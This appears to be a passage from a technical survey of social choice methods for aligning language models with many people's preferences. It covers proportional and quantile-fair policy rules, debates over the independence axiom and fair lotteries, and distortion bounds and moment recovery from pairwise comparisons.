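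The centroid is a poor choice because it does not depend on anyone's preferences. The *max-quantile* rule instead uses a binary search to find the largest q that some policy achieves, solving a linear program at each step to check whether a policy can give every voter the required reward. Among the policies that achieve this q, it returns the one with the highest total reward. In the group of two camps, it selects B when b = 0.7 (q = 70%) and the even lottery when b = 0.45 (q = 55%). The sizes of the camps do not affect the result, so the rule protects individuals but does not give larger groups more say. The 37% guarantee is also modest, because it compares the policy only with random behaviour.

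### Approval and Borda scores by volume

Under *α-approval*, a voter approves a policy if they rank it at α or higher, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At α = 1, this is plurality voting, in which voters approve only their best policies. For α up to 1/e, some policy has everybody's approval, so the problem is easy.

Finding the policy with the most approvals is hard when the approval threshold α is high. Alamdari and colleagues show that plurality can encode the standard network problem of finding the largest set of points with no two connected. Each point becomes a voter, and each connection becomes a state with two actions, one for each voter it joins. A policy is best for a voter only if it always takes that voter's action in all of their states, so two connected voters cannot both be satisfied. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a share 1/n^(1/2 − ε) of the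 maximum number of approvals, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. They also prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard for every α above 7/8. In practice, they use a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable per voter, which was manageable at the size of their experiments.

The Borda version adds up the voters' ranks. In the group of two camps it selects B when b = 0.7, with an average rank of 0.7, and A when b = 0.45, with an average of 0.6. The ordinary Borda count puts A first in both cases. No fast algorithm is known for the volume version, and Alamdari and colleagues suspect that none exists. The problem becomes a manageable convex one if the best policy gives every voter a reward above the most common value among random policies. A q-quantile fair policy achieves at least a share q of the best possible Borda score, since its average rank is at least q and no average exceeds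 1.

### An experiment with warehouses

To test these rules, Alamdari and colleagues simulated an inspector who can monitor at most one of five warehouses at a time. Each warehouse is normal, risky or in an incident, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. Monitoring returns a warehouse to normal, and an unmonitored one tends to get worse. Voters receive a small penalty for monitoring and a large one for incidents at the warehouses they care about. One scenario had five voters who each cared about a different warehouse, and the other had ten voters who cared about random subsets. They estimated the voters' ranks from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten simulated environments.

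The table shows two measures. Both use rewards rescaled so that each voter's worst policy scores 0 and best scores 1. The Gini index measures inequality, so lower is better. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the rewards, so higher is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 voters | Nash welfare, 5 voters | Gini, 10 voters | Nash welfare, 10 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
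| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The max-quantile rule gave the most equal results. With ten voters its Nash welfare was slightly below that of the approval and Borda rules, though the differences are close to the margin of error. Plurality, which is not in the table, served one voter perfectly and ignored almost everybody else.

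The experiment's setup contributed a lot to the weak results for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. The researchers multiplied each voter's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of voters, so one voter's losses could count 40 times as much as another's, and these two rules used the rewards without rescaling them to a common range. The experiment confirms that adding up rewards on arbitrary scales is unfair. It didn't include the Nash rule or a rule that rescales every voter's rewards to the same range before adding them up, so it doesn't show that volume is better than either.

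Each rule took less than ten minutes to compute, and sampling the random policies took less than two hours per simulated environment, with 20 processes running in parallel. Alamdari and colleagues say going beyond thousands of voters, states and actions will require better algorithms. They expect that no reasonable rule of this kind is strategyproof. But lying may be difficult in practice if the developer infers rewards from people's behaviour, since a voter would have to act out false preferences.

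### Written statements and societal consent

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) later applied the same ideas to text in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They look for a statement in the proportional veto core when the number of possible statements is practically infinite. They replace volume with an unknown probability distribution over statements, and their algorithm gets information about the distribution and the voters only through queries. It finds a statement in an approximate version of the core with high probability, and they prove that no algorithm can do so with fewer queries. The method still depends on a baseline, because a group's veto covers a share of whatever statements the distribution tends to produce. Changing the source of the statements can therefore change what a minority can block.

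*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats writing as a Markov decision process, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Its algorithm lists complete statements, finds the Nash mixture over them, and converts that mixture into a probability for each next token. The resulting policy is in the core, whereas when opinions are polarised, a group can object to a policy that maximises total utility. Fairness applies to the distribution over statements, so any single statement drawn from it may still favour one side.

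The veto core can also fail when voters find most options acceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should permit, and describes a case in which almost everybody approves almost every option, yet nobody approves the only option in the veto core. In the paper's version, voters cannot help block an option they approve. In a further variant, a minority's blocking power depends on how many people approve the options it challenges. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes another way to balance majority power against minority protection, using a parameter k that ranges from a veto based on first choices to Moulin's original proposal.

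Proportional rules depend on the size of each part of the group, but language-model developers often have only anonymous comparisons. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows how to infer from such comparisons which divisions of the population are possible, and trains a policy in proportion to them. An adjustable setting moves the policy towards the Condorcet winner. The comparisons are usually consistent with a range of divisions. In the group of two camps, the larger camp wins every comparison by 60 to 40. The same figures would result if 20% of the voters ranked A over B over C, 40% ranked A over C over B, and 40% ranked B over C over A. Random dictatorship would then have to give B the 40% that it gives C in the original group.

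## Whether the group's ranking of mixtures must be linear

When b = 0.45, a group that adds up utilities chooses A with certainty, while the Nash rule gives A 60% and C 40%. The first group's ranking of lotteries satisfies the independence axiom, but the Nash rule's ranking violates it.

### The independence axiom for groups

The independence axiom requires a group to keep its ranking of two lotteries when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions.

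Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* uses the example of a game show that flips a coin. On heads, a charity gives $1 million to a county's schools, and on tails, the contestant gets the key to a locked box. A contestant who does not care which of two counties gets the money should not care which one the show assigns to heads.

Suppose the group is indifferent between p and q. By independence, a coin toss between p and q is as good as a coin toss between q and q, which is q. If the group instead strictly prefers p to q, the toss is worse than p. So a coin toss between two options is never strictly better than both.

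The main argument for the axiom is about consistency over time. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, present it with a two-stage lottery. With some probability the group gets q, and otherwise it chooses between r and s. Suppose that it prefers r to s, but that before the first stage it prefers the plan "q or s" to the plan "q or r", and so adopts the plan with s. If q does not come up, the group can still choose freely between r and s. If it considers only what can still happen, it picks r and abandons its plan.

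A group can avoid such reversals by satisfying independence or by letting the lost chance of q affect its later choice. Epstein and Segal use Peter Hammond's term "consequentialism" for the rule that forgone possibilities must not affect later choices, and reject that rule for groups.

Brandl and Brandt rely on consistency between menus instead. In their budget example, the chosen mixture does not change if the delegates withdraw Z, which has no share in it. If the group would also choose that mixture when a different fourth proposal replaces Z, it would still choose it with all five proposals available. Continuous and convex preferences guarantee this consistency even without independence or transitivity, but it does not prevent a group from reconsidering a plan halfway through.

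### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that independence leaves no room for fair procedures. Suppose two identical people need the same kidney, and each has utility 1 with it and 0 without it. Giving it to the first produces utilities of (1, 0), and giving it to the second, (0, 1). A coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The sum is 1 in all three cases, so a group that adds up utilities is indifferent among the three. Diamond thought the coin toss was strictly better, because it gives both people a fair chance.

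The objection applies to more than sums of utilities. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace it to *State Dominance*, the condition that one plan is at least as good as another overall if its result is at least as good however the uncertainty turns out. The coin toss gives the kidney to the first person on heads, just as the outright gift does, and to the second person on tails, which is equally good. State Dominance therefore makes the toss and the gift equally good, even for a group that cares about inequality in the final results.

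A small difference in utility makes the conflict sharper. If the first person would get a utility of 1.001 from the kidney, giving it to them scores 1.001 and tossing the coin scores 1.0005. A group that adds up utilities must then refuse to toss the coin.

Some reasons for drawing lots are compatible with independence. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because lots guard against partiality. If a draw prevents bribery or resentment, its results are better than those of an official's decision, and a linear ranking can reflect that difference. Diamond objects that the draw is better even when there is no bribery or resentment to prevent.

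### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi denied that the toss makes anything more equal. As Segal summarises the argument, one person ends up with the kidney and the other with nothing, whichever method the group uses. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), Harsanyi called the axioms of expected utility "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions".

He also argued in 1975 that, even if chance had moral value, nature already provides it. He asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Few people would want a government to redistribute everyone's genes at random, even though this would give everyone an equal chance of getting the best ones.

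A group that prefers a coin toss to an outright gift also has trouble deciding when to stop. Once the first person has won, handing over the kidney is again an outright gift, so the group seems to have the same reason to toss again. If it considers only what can still happen, it will keep tossing and never hand over the kidney.

Harsanyi's position also has awkward consequences. Epstein and Segal imagine a future in which transplants are free and safe. When somebody's organ fails, the state could leave the patient with the failed organ, or draw lots and force the person drawn to exchange organs with the patient. If everybody's utilities are alike, a group that adds them up is indifferent between the two.

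### Describing fairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome keeps the axioms, arguing in *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of his book *Weighing Goods*, that judgments of what is better satisfy expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson explain that, on this approach to Diamond's case, unfair treatment belongs in the description of the outcome if it matters. "The first person gets the kidney after a fair draw" and "the first person gets the kidney without a draw" are then different outcomes, so they can have different utilities.

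Suppose that being denied a fair draw lowers the loser's utility by 0.1. The outright gift then has a total utility of 0.9, while the toss has a total of 1 whichever way the coin lands. The group therefore prefers the toss without violating State Dominance. It has no reason to toss again, because the loser has already had a fair draw.

Under this reply, almost any violation of the axiom disappears if the group may divide outcomes finely enough, so the axiom has little content until somebody decides which differences count. Decision theory may not be able to settle that, because the standard theory, according to *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, assumes from the start that the description of a decision captures everything relevant to the person deciding.

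Including "wins a fair toss" in an outcome also creates a technical problem. Harsanyi's theorem uses every lottery over the outcomes, so it would need a lottery that produces this outcome for certain, which is impossible.

Redescribing the outcomes doesn't make the group's ranking linear over the original mixtures either. If a 90–10 draw is less fair than an even one, the utility of giving the first person the kidney depends on the probabilities used. The group's indifference lines in the triangle of lotteries are then not straight and parallel. The ranking is linear only in a larger space of outcomes.

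*Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) develops a related theory in which the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson go further and treat a chance of getting the kidney as a good in itself, with possibly diminishing returns. If a 50% chance is worth 0.6 to each of the two people, the coin toss has a total value of 1.2, and even a planner who only adds up what is good for people will choose it.

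But people may also dislike risk. In one of Bradley and Stefánsson's examples, a chance p of the kidney is worth only p² of its full value. A half chance is then worth 0.25 to each patient, so the toss has a total value of 0.5, half that of an outright gift. They prove that if everyone has the same attitude to risk and the planner respects unanimous preferences between prospects, the planner prefers the toss exactly when the planner is more averse to inequality than the individuals are to risk. In this approach, the voters' own utilities are no longer linear.

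### A non-linear welfare function

Epstein and Segal keep linear utility for individuals and weaken independence only for the group. They retain strong Pareto and continuity, and add two axioms:

- *Mixture symmetry.* If the group is indifferent between p and q, it is also indifferent between αp + (1 − α)q and (1 − α)p + αq.
- *Randomisation preference.* If the group is indifferent between p and q, but somebody strictly prefers p and somebody else strictly prefers q, the group strictly prefers an even coin toss to either.

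They prove that these axioms hold exactly when the group ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities. The function must increase with each person's utility, and it must favour the midpoint between any two different utility vectors that it scores equally. For two people, one such function is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where the utilities are non-negative and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. With λ = 0.5, giving the kidney to either person scores 0.5 and an even toss scores 0.75. A toss that favours either person by two to one scores 0.72. If λ were 1, W would be the square of the total utility and would rank lotteries as the total does.

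W requires more comparison between people than a sum does. Both require a common unit for utility gains, but W also requires a common zero because it depends on how equal people's utility levels are.

Epstein and Segal answer the problem of endless tossing by letting the welfare function change as chance events occur. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. The group maximises the product of their expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives both an expected utility of 7.

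After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2, a product of 24. Giving the loser all the money would produce 10 and 3, a product of 30. A group that chose again by the product after the toss would therefore abandon its plan. But if it always did so, each person's expected utility before the toss would be 6.5 instead of 7, so both would be worse off.

To carry out the original plan, the group must replace u₁u₂ with u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, where the first person is the winner. The original split then scores 172 and the alternative 156. The group can now follow its plan, but only by adding less weight to the loser's utility than to the winner's, because the loser would have done better if the coin had landed the other way.

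The same idea answers Harsanyi's point about genes. If nature has already made a fair draw, another draw has no value and may do harm. But Epstein and Segal's theory does not specify when the history of draws begins. Suppose the state must conscript one of two people who differ only in eye colour. If it always conscripts the one with green eyes, birth could count as the draw. Or the group could decide that the two still have equal claims and toss a coin. Epstein and Segal accept that their axioms do not determine which description to use.

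The result also depends on group size. The version of W for n people ranks lotteries by the square of average utility minus a constant K times the variance of people's utilities, where K = (1 − λ)/(n + λ − 1). With λ = 0.5, K is 1/3 for two people but about 0.005 for 100. With 60 voters in the larger camp, 40 in the smaller and b = 0.45, W selects A for certain at every λ from 0 up to 1, as adding up utilities does. This version therefore gives Diamond's two patients a coin toss but gives the 40% minority no share. Epstein and Segal say λ would presumably have to depend on population size if the function were to cover populations of different sizes.

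Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, also argue that Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism can overlook distribution. They apply a utilitarian condition to society's choices instead of its preferences.

### Chances before the draw and results after it

A group can want people to have equal chances before a draw (*ex ante* fairness) or equal results after it (*ex post* fairness). The two-camp example with b = 0.45 shows how these can conflict. An even lottery between A and C gives both camps equal chances, but after a single draw one camp has 1 and the other has 0, while B gives everyone 0.45. Someone who wants the worst-off people to end up as well off as possible would choose B, even though every voter prefers the lottery.

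Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, describes this as a choice between social rationality and the Pareto principle. Harsanyi's theorem rules out a group that satisfies both and cares about how utility is distributed. *Ex ante egalitarians*, such as Diamond, as well as Epstein and Segal, respect unanimous preferences between lotteries and give up the requirement that the group follow expected utility theory. *Ex post egalitarians* keep that requirement and apply their concern for equality to final outcomes, so they must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference.

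Philosophers dispute whether a person can be owed a chance. Broome's account of fairness requires that people with equal claims be treated equally, not that anyone's claim be satisfied. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that fairness is perfect if all the claimants get the same amount, even if that is nothing at all. On this account, destroying the kidney would be perfectly fair, though wasteful. In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal denies that fairness applies directly to chances and argues that equalising people's prospects has no value in itself.

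A group that only adds up utilities avoids this conflict if everyone accepts the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that ex ante and ex post criteria are compatible under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, where people may have different beliefs. If the camps disagree about how likely a policy is to work, even a utilitarian must decide whether to respect a preference between plans that all the camps share.

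### One draw or many

Most of these arguments concern a single draw that leaves a loser, which is different from using a mixture many times. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions, each time drawing A with probability 60% and C with probability 40%. There is about a 95% chance that between 570 and 630 answers will be A. A voter in the smaller camp who cares about all the answers equally gets an average utility close to 0.4, whereas a single draw would give 0 or 1.

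Harsanyi's first reply fails here because the final result really is divided between the camps. The puzzle about tossing again doesn't arise either, since the plan is to make a new draw each time, and a divided budget needs no draw.

The case for independence is weaker for shares like these. Epstein and Segal point out that the case relies on heads and tails excluding each other. Someone who is indifferent between a bottle of wine and a steak may not care which one a coin toss assigns to heads. But they may still prefer two thirds of the bottle with a third of the steak to a third of the bottle with two thirds of the steak, or the reverse, because they consume both together.

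However, if a voter's utility is linear in the number of answers, drawing once and using the winner for all 1,000 answers has the same expected utility as drawing separately each time. If every voter's utility is linear, a group that prefers the guaranteed split is responding to something none of its members cares about. Suppose the split gives A and C 49% of the answers each and wastes the other 2%. Each camp gets 0.49 for certain, while a single even toss for all the answers gives each an expected 0.5. A group that multiplies the final utilities prefers the wasteful split, even though all its members prefer the toss.

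Draws also have to be counted from each voter's point of view. A person who asks the model one question faces a single draw, even if the model answers millions of other people. Choosing one of two models at random and deploying it everywhere is a single draw for everybody.

### The five views compared

The table shows the choice each view implies for the group of two camps, using the stated utilities and weighting every voter equally. It lists the main axioms at issue and leaves out the penalty that language-model training adds to the reward.

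| View | b = 0.7 | b = 0.45 | Keeps | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up utilities | B | A | Independence; PO over all lotteries | IIA; PMC |
| Fit one reward | A | A | Independence; PO on the listed options if scores are free | PMC; PO over all lotteries |
| Respect unanimity and majorities (LCPO) | A | A | Independence; PO and PMC on the listed options | PO over all lotteries; separability |
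| Choose a maximal lottery | A | A | PO and IIA, if voters use pairwise utility | Independence; transitivity |
| Give each part a share (Nash rule) | B | 60% A, 40% C | PO over all lotteries; core fair share | Independence; strategyproofness |

Random dictatorship, another rule that gives each part a share, keeps strategyproofness but gives up PO over lotteries.

The two views that give up independence do so for different reasons. Maximal lotteries require cyclic group preferences but do not support Diamond's preference for a coin toss. The expected majority margin of an even toss between p and q against p is half the margin of q against p, and its margin against q is half the margin of p against q. These margins are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the toss cannot beat both p and q. In Diamond's case the two patients tie, so every lottery between them is maximal, including the certain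 gift to either one. The first three views also leave them tied. Only the rules that divide the mixture into shares select the even toss.

### What could settle the dispute

Harsanyi's theorem and Epstein and Segal's theorem are both valid, but they start from different premises about groups. Further proofs alone cannot settle which premises to accept, and people mostly judge them by their consequences in particular cases. Diamond's example counts against independence. The endless tossing counts against a group that drops independence while considering only what can still happen. The lower weight for the loser counts against Epstein and Segal's remedy.

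Experiments could test why people prefer a coin toss by asking them to allocate a kidney when bribery is impossible and neither patient will ever learn how the decision was made. If the preference disappears, a group with a linear ranking can account for it through the effects of the draw. If it persists, the group needs either a richer description of outcomes or a non-linear ranking to accommodate it. Neither result would show that people are right to prefer the coin toss.

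It also matters whether the preference for a fair draw belongs to the group or to its members. In Epstein and Segal's model, individuals care only about their own expected utility, and only the group's ranking favours the toss. Segal contrasts this with a 2002 model by Karni and Safra, in which each person has a ranking based on fairness as well as one based on self-interest. If voters value fair draws, a developer or planner could try to measure that and include it in the voters' utilities. Bradley and Stefánsson think that people do value chances in this way, and cite choices between known and unknown probabilities as evidence. They also hold that having a chance can be good for people who do not care about it, which no measurement of preferences could confirm.

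In a given application, how many draws affect each voter may matter more than any of the considerations above. A city that divides its budget every year can give a minority its share in money, but if a hospital has only one kidney to allocate, the patient who loses the draw will have had only a chance of receiving the kidney.

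## What comparisons reveal about linear preferences

In the group of two camps, the voters rank the options the same way whether b is 0.7 or 0.45, so their rankings do not show whether B is a good compromise. A group that maximises the sum or product of utilities needs this information. Theorists have worked out how much welfare a group can lose by choosing without it, and which further questions would reveal it.

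### Distortion

The *distortion* of a voting rule is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable social welfare to the welfare the rule achieves, over all utilities that fit the voters' rankings. Suppose we know that each camp's utilities run from 0 to 1, but not how much either camp values B. Then A's average utility is 0.6 and C's is 0.4, but B's could be anything from 0 to 1.

If the group picks A, the worst case is that B is worth 1 to everybody, and the ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Picking C gives a worst-case ratio of 2.5. The ratio for B has no upper limit, since B may be worth nothing to anyone. A lottery that gives A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7 has a lower worst-case ratio than any single option. Its ratio is 1.4 if B is worth either 1 or 0 to everybody, and lower in between.

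Without any assumption about utilities, every deterministic rule has unlimited distortion. Theorists therefore often assume that each voter's utilities are non-negative and sum to 1. With m options, the distortion of the best deterministic rule then grows in proportion to m², and that of the best randomised rule in proportion to √m. These bounds are of little use for language models, which can produce a practically unlimited number of responses.

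### Bounds that depend on the number of features

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik prove bounds that depend on the number of features, d, and not on the number of options or voters. They make three assumptions:

- All entries of the options' feature vectors and the voters' parameter vectors are non-negative.
- The entries of each vector sum to 1.
- Each voter's parameter vector equals the average feature vector of some lottery over the options.

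The second assumption prevents a single voter with one very large weight from outweighing everyone else. The third ensures that every voter values at least one option. If the options are the d unit vectors, each with a single feature, the model reduces to the ordinary one in which utilities sum to 1.

The first assumption is restrictive. If "brevity" is a feature, a voter who likes long answers doesn't fit the model unless length is also a feature, and text embeddings often have negative entries. As with the Nash rule, the zero point matters, because adding a constant to everyone's utilities changes the ratio.

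An advantage of the model is that adding a second copy of an option leaves d unchanged and rules out none of the parameter vectors that fitted the original rankings.

The bounds depend on whether the rule uses the options' feature vectors or only the rankings.

| Information used | Randomised rules | Deterministic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings and feature vectors | Order √d, the best possible | Best rule between order d² and order d³ |
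| Rankings only | At most order d | No known bound in terms of d |

The d³ bound comes from a rule called *maximum coordinate plurality*. For each feature, the rule selects the option with the most of that feature. This leaves at most d options, and the winner is the one that the most voters rank first among them.

The proof starts with a voter's d weights, which sum to 1, so at least one of them is 1/d or more. By the third assumption, some lottery has an average of at least 1/d on that feature, so the option selected for it also has at least 1/d. The voter's utility for that option is therefore at least 1/d². With at most d options in the vote, the winner is the favourite of at least n/d of the n voters, which gives a total utility of at least n/d³. No option's total utility can exceed n, so the distortion is at most d³.

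Ordinary plurality voting does worse, because its distortion also grows with the number of options or voters, whichever is smaller.

The d² lower bound is an older result for the ordinary model. Let the options be the d unit vectors. Two of them, a and b, are nobody's favourite, and the other d − 2 are each the favourite of equally many voters. Half the voters rank a second and half rank b second. If a rule picks a or b, the pick may be worth nothing, because everyone may care only about their favourite. If it picks somebody's favourite, the voters who rank it first may be indifferent between all the options and so value it at only 1/d, while nobody else values it at all. Half the voters may value a at one half, so a may be worth about d²/4 times as much as the pick.

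### A lottery over committees

Randomising reduces the worst case to order √d. The construction has two parts, and the first guarantees every voter a little. It chooses the lottery whose average feature vector x has the largest possible product of entries. This is the Nash mixture for d imaginary voters who each care about one feature. By the inequality that characterises the Nash mixture, every actual voter v satisfies

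v₁/x₁ + v₂/x₂ + … + v_d/x_d ≤ d.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

1 = (Σ vᵢ)² ≤ (Σ vᵢ/xᵢ)·(Σ vᵢxᵢ),

so the voter's expected utility, Σ vᵢxᵢ, is at least 1/d.

The second part uses a *stable lottery*, which draws a committee of k options instead of a single one. The lottery is stable if, for every option c, the expected number of voters who prefer c to every member of the committee is at most n/k. Cheng and colleagues proved in 2020 that such a lottery exists for any set of rankings.

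To make a choice, the rule tosses a coin. On heads, it draws a committee of about √d options from a stable lottery and picks one member at random. On tails, it uses the first lottery. Let W* be the total utility of the best option, and let W₁ and W₂ be the expected totals after heads and tails. Most voters like some committee member at least as much as the best option. The expected number of exceptions is at most n/√d, and each exception costs at most 1. The committee's members together therefore have an expected total of at least W* − n/√d. Since the rule picks one of √d members,

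√d·W₁ ≥ W* − n/√d.

The first lottery gives W₂ ≥ n/d, so √d·W₂ ≥ n/√d. Adding the two inequalities gives √d·(W₁ + W₂) ≥ W*. The rule's expected welfare is half of W₁ + W₂, so its distortion is at most 2√d.

No rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose the voters form √d equal groups with different favourites. Any lottery gives some group's favourite a probability of at most 1/√d. If that group cares only about its favourite and everyone else is indifferent among all the options, the best option has an average utility of about 1/√d, while the lottery achieves at most about 2/d.

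If only rankings are available, drawing a committee of 2d options from a stable lottery and then picking one of its members at random gives a distortion of at most 4d. The distortion of random dictatorship is somewhere between order d and order d³. Its weakness is the same as in the example of the two camps at b = 0.7. Suppose d − 1 groups of equal size have different favourites but share a second choice that they like almost as much. Random dictatorship never picks this second choice, even though the option's total utility is almost d − 1 times that of any favourite.

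### Recommendations and survey answers

These bounds describe the worst set of rankings, but Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik also show how to find the best option or lottery for a group's actual rankings. Total welfare depends only on the average of the voters' parameter vectors, and the rankings confine this average to a region with flat sides. For any proposed lottery, linear programs can find the point in the region where the lottery does worst. The method uses these worst points to improve the lottery until it can't be improved further.

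They tested the new method on film ratings from MovieLens, using samples of 100 voters and 25 films, and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. They estimated the films' features by factorising the table of ratings, and used compressed text embeddings as features for the statements. The new method had the lowest worst-case distortion in both datasets, as it was designed to, and its lead over standard rules appeared to grow with the number of features.

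Worst-case distortion fell as the number of features, d, rose, even though the theoretical lower bounds rise with d. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik call this somewhat surprising. The lower bounds assume at least as many options as features, so they do not apply to five statements described by more than five features. The film data fit the linear model by construction, because the researchers derived the voters' and films' vectors from the same factorisation. The experiments therefore suggest that typical rankings are less harmful than the worst ones, but they do not test whether people's utilities are linear.

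### One comparison per voter

Distortion analysis takes voters' rankings as given. In their 2026 paper on few queries, Ge and colleagues instead let the developer choose the questions. The developer can sample voters from a large population but asks each voter only one or two questions. A group's total utility for an option depends only on the average parameter vector, so the developer's first task is to find that average.

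One comparison per voter is enough. Treat each comparison as a direction q in feature space, drawn uniformly at random. Record q if the voter prefers the first option, and the zero vector otherwise. For a voter with parameter vector θ of length 1, the recorded vectors are the directions within 90 degrees of θ. For each of these there is an equally likely mirror image on the other side of θ, so the sideways parts cancel and the average points along θ:

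E[q · 1{⟨θ, q⟩ ≥ 0}] = c·θ,

where the braces stand for 1 if the voter prefers the first option and 0 if not. The constant c is the same for every voter, because rotating θ just rotates the picture. It is 1/π in two dimensions, 1/4 in three, and at least 1/√(2πd) in d dimensions. The average over the whole population is therefore c times the average parameter vector, and dividing by c gives the answer. The same symmetry explains why a Bradley-Terry fit to perfectly balanced comparisons adds up the voters' scaled utilities.

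Single comparisons can reveal intensity, as the group of two camps shows. Suppose the developer asks each voter to choose between B and a lottery that gives A with probability t and C otherwise, drawing a new random t between 0 and 1 each time. Voters in the larger camp choose B when t is less than b, and voters in the smaller camp choose B when 1 − t is less than b. The share of answers for B is therefore b, which is 70% in one case and 45% in the other.

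The developer needs on the order of (d/ε²)·log(1/δ) voters to estimate the average parameter vector to within ε with probability 1 − δ. For embeddings with 768 features and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 76,800, which must still be multiplied by the logarithm and an unspecified constant. If the estimate is within ε and no option's feature vector is longer than L, choosing the option with the highest estimated welfare loses at most 2εL compared with the best option.

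### Why one answer hides the spread

Many different populations have the same average. Let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). Suppose half the voters in one population have parameter vector e₁ and the other half have −e₁, while a second population is split evenly between e₂ and −e₂. In both populations, the two halves give opposite answers to any comparison, apart from ties, so every comparison splits 50–50 however many voters the developer asks.

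An option with feature vector e₁ gives half the voters in the first population a utility of 1 and the other half −1. In the second population, it gives everyone 0. The average is 0 in both, so a group that adds up utilities values the option equally in either population. A group that dislikes inequality would want to avoid the option only in the first population, but it cannot tell from single comparisons which population it has.

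Asking each voter two questions, one for the direction (1, 1) and one for (1, −1), distinguishes the two populations. In the first population, voters at e₁ say yes to both and voters at −e₁ say no to both, so each voter's answers match. In the second, voters at e₂ say yes and then no, and voters at −e₂ say no and then yes, so each voter's answers differ. The developer has to know which answers came from the same person, and this information is usually not kept in preference datasets.

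### Recovering the whole distribution

The *moments* of the population are averages of products of the voters' weights. The first moments are the averages of θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The second moments are averages of products such as θ₁² and θ₁θ₂, and they determine how much the utility of any option varies among voters.

With k comparisons per voter, the developer can recover the kth moments by the same argument. For k = 2, the developer records a table for each voter. If the voter says yes to both directions, q and q′, the table contains the product of each entry of q with each entry of q′. Otherwise it contains zeros. The average of these tables is c² times the table of second moments.

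Ge and colleagues also prove that two comparisons per voter are enough to determine every moment, and so the whole distribution. Single comparisons determine the average of any polynomial that changes sign when θ is replaced by −θ, such as θ₁ or θ₁θ₂², but not the average of one that is unchanged, such as θ₁². Any product of weights that is unchanged can be split into two factors that each change sign. For example, θ₁²θ₂² is θ₁ times θ₁θ₂². The developer can use one of a voter's two answers for each factor and multiply the results.

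The price is the number of voters. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Quantity | Comparisons per voter | Sufficient number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average parameter vector | 1 | d/ε² |
| Second moments | 2 | d/ε² |
| kth moments | k | (2π)^k·k·d^⌈k/2⌉/ε² |
| kth moments | 2 | k·(d + 1)^(3k + 2)/ε² |

Finding the spread therefore takes about as many voters as finding the average. Higher moments are much harder to estimate when each voter answers only two comparisons. For fourth moments with ten features, the bound (before dividing by ε²) is about 620,000 voters if each answers four comparisons, but about 1.5 quadrillion if each answers two. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer voters.

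A single *graded* comparison can replace the two ordinary ones. The voter reports whether they prefer the first option by at least some threshold τ. If the direction is e₁ and τ is 0.5, half of the first population says yes and nobody in the second does. Graded answers identify the whole distribution for almost every τ between 0 and 1, and the first two moments for every τ in that range. But the formula for recovering higher moments divides by a number that is zero at certain thresholds, and Ge and colleagues have no sample bound for it. The method also requires "strongly prefer" to mean the same thing to everyone, which is hard to ensure in a survey.

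Moments can also be used for other objectives. If every voter's utility for an option is between 1 and 4, the first three moments approximate the average logarithm of utility, which the Nash rule maximises, to within 0.01. Choosing a set of options so that each voter likes at least one is more demanding. The number of moments the proof uses grows in proportion to d/ε, which is impractical for large embeddings.

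### An apparent contradiction

Halpern and colleagues explain that we cannot tell from the win rate between two responses which has the higher social welfare, unless the chance of preferring one is a linear function of the difference in their utilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise finds that developers cannot learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. In the result above, however, one anonymous comparison per voter is enough.

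A Bradley-Terry example shows how the impossibility arises. If all voters are indifferent between a and b, each option wins half the time. The same happens if about 32% of voters prefer a by 5 units and the rest prefer b by 1 unit, even though a is then ahead by about 0.9 units on average. The win rates match because the logistic curve flattens out, so a gap of 5 moves the win rate by much less than five times what a gap of 1 does.

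The positive result avoids this by making two assumptions that the impossibility result does not. The first is that every voter's parameter vector has length 1. This convention affects how much each voter counts, as the earlier example about accuracy and brevity showed, and error-free comparisons cannot reveal a vector's length. The method finds the option that is best under this convention.

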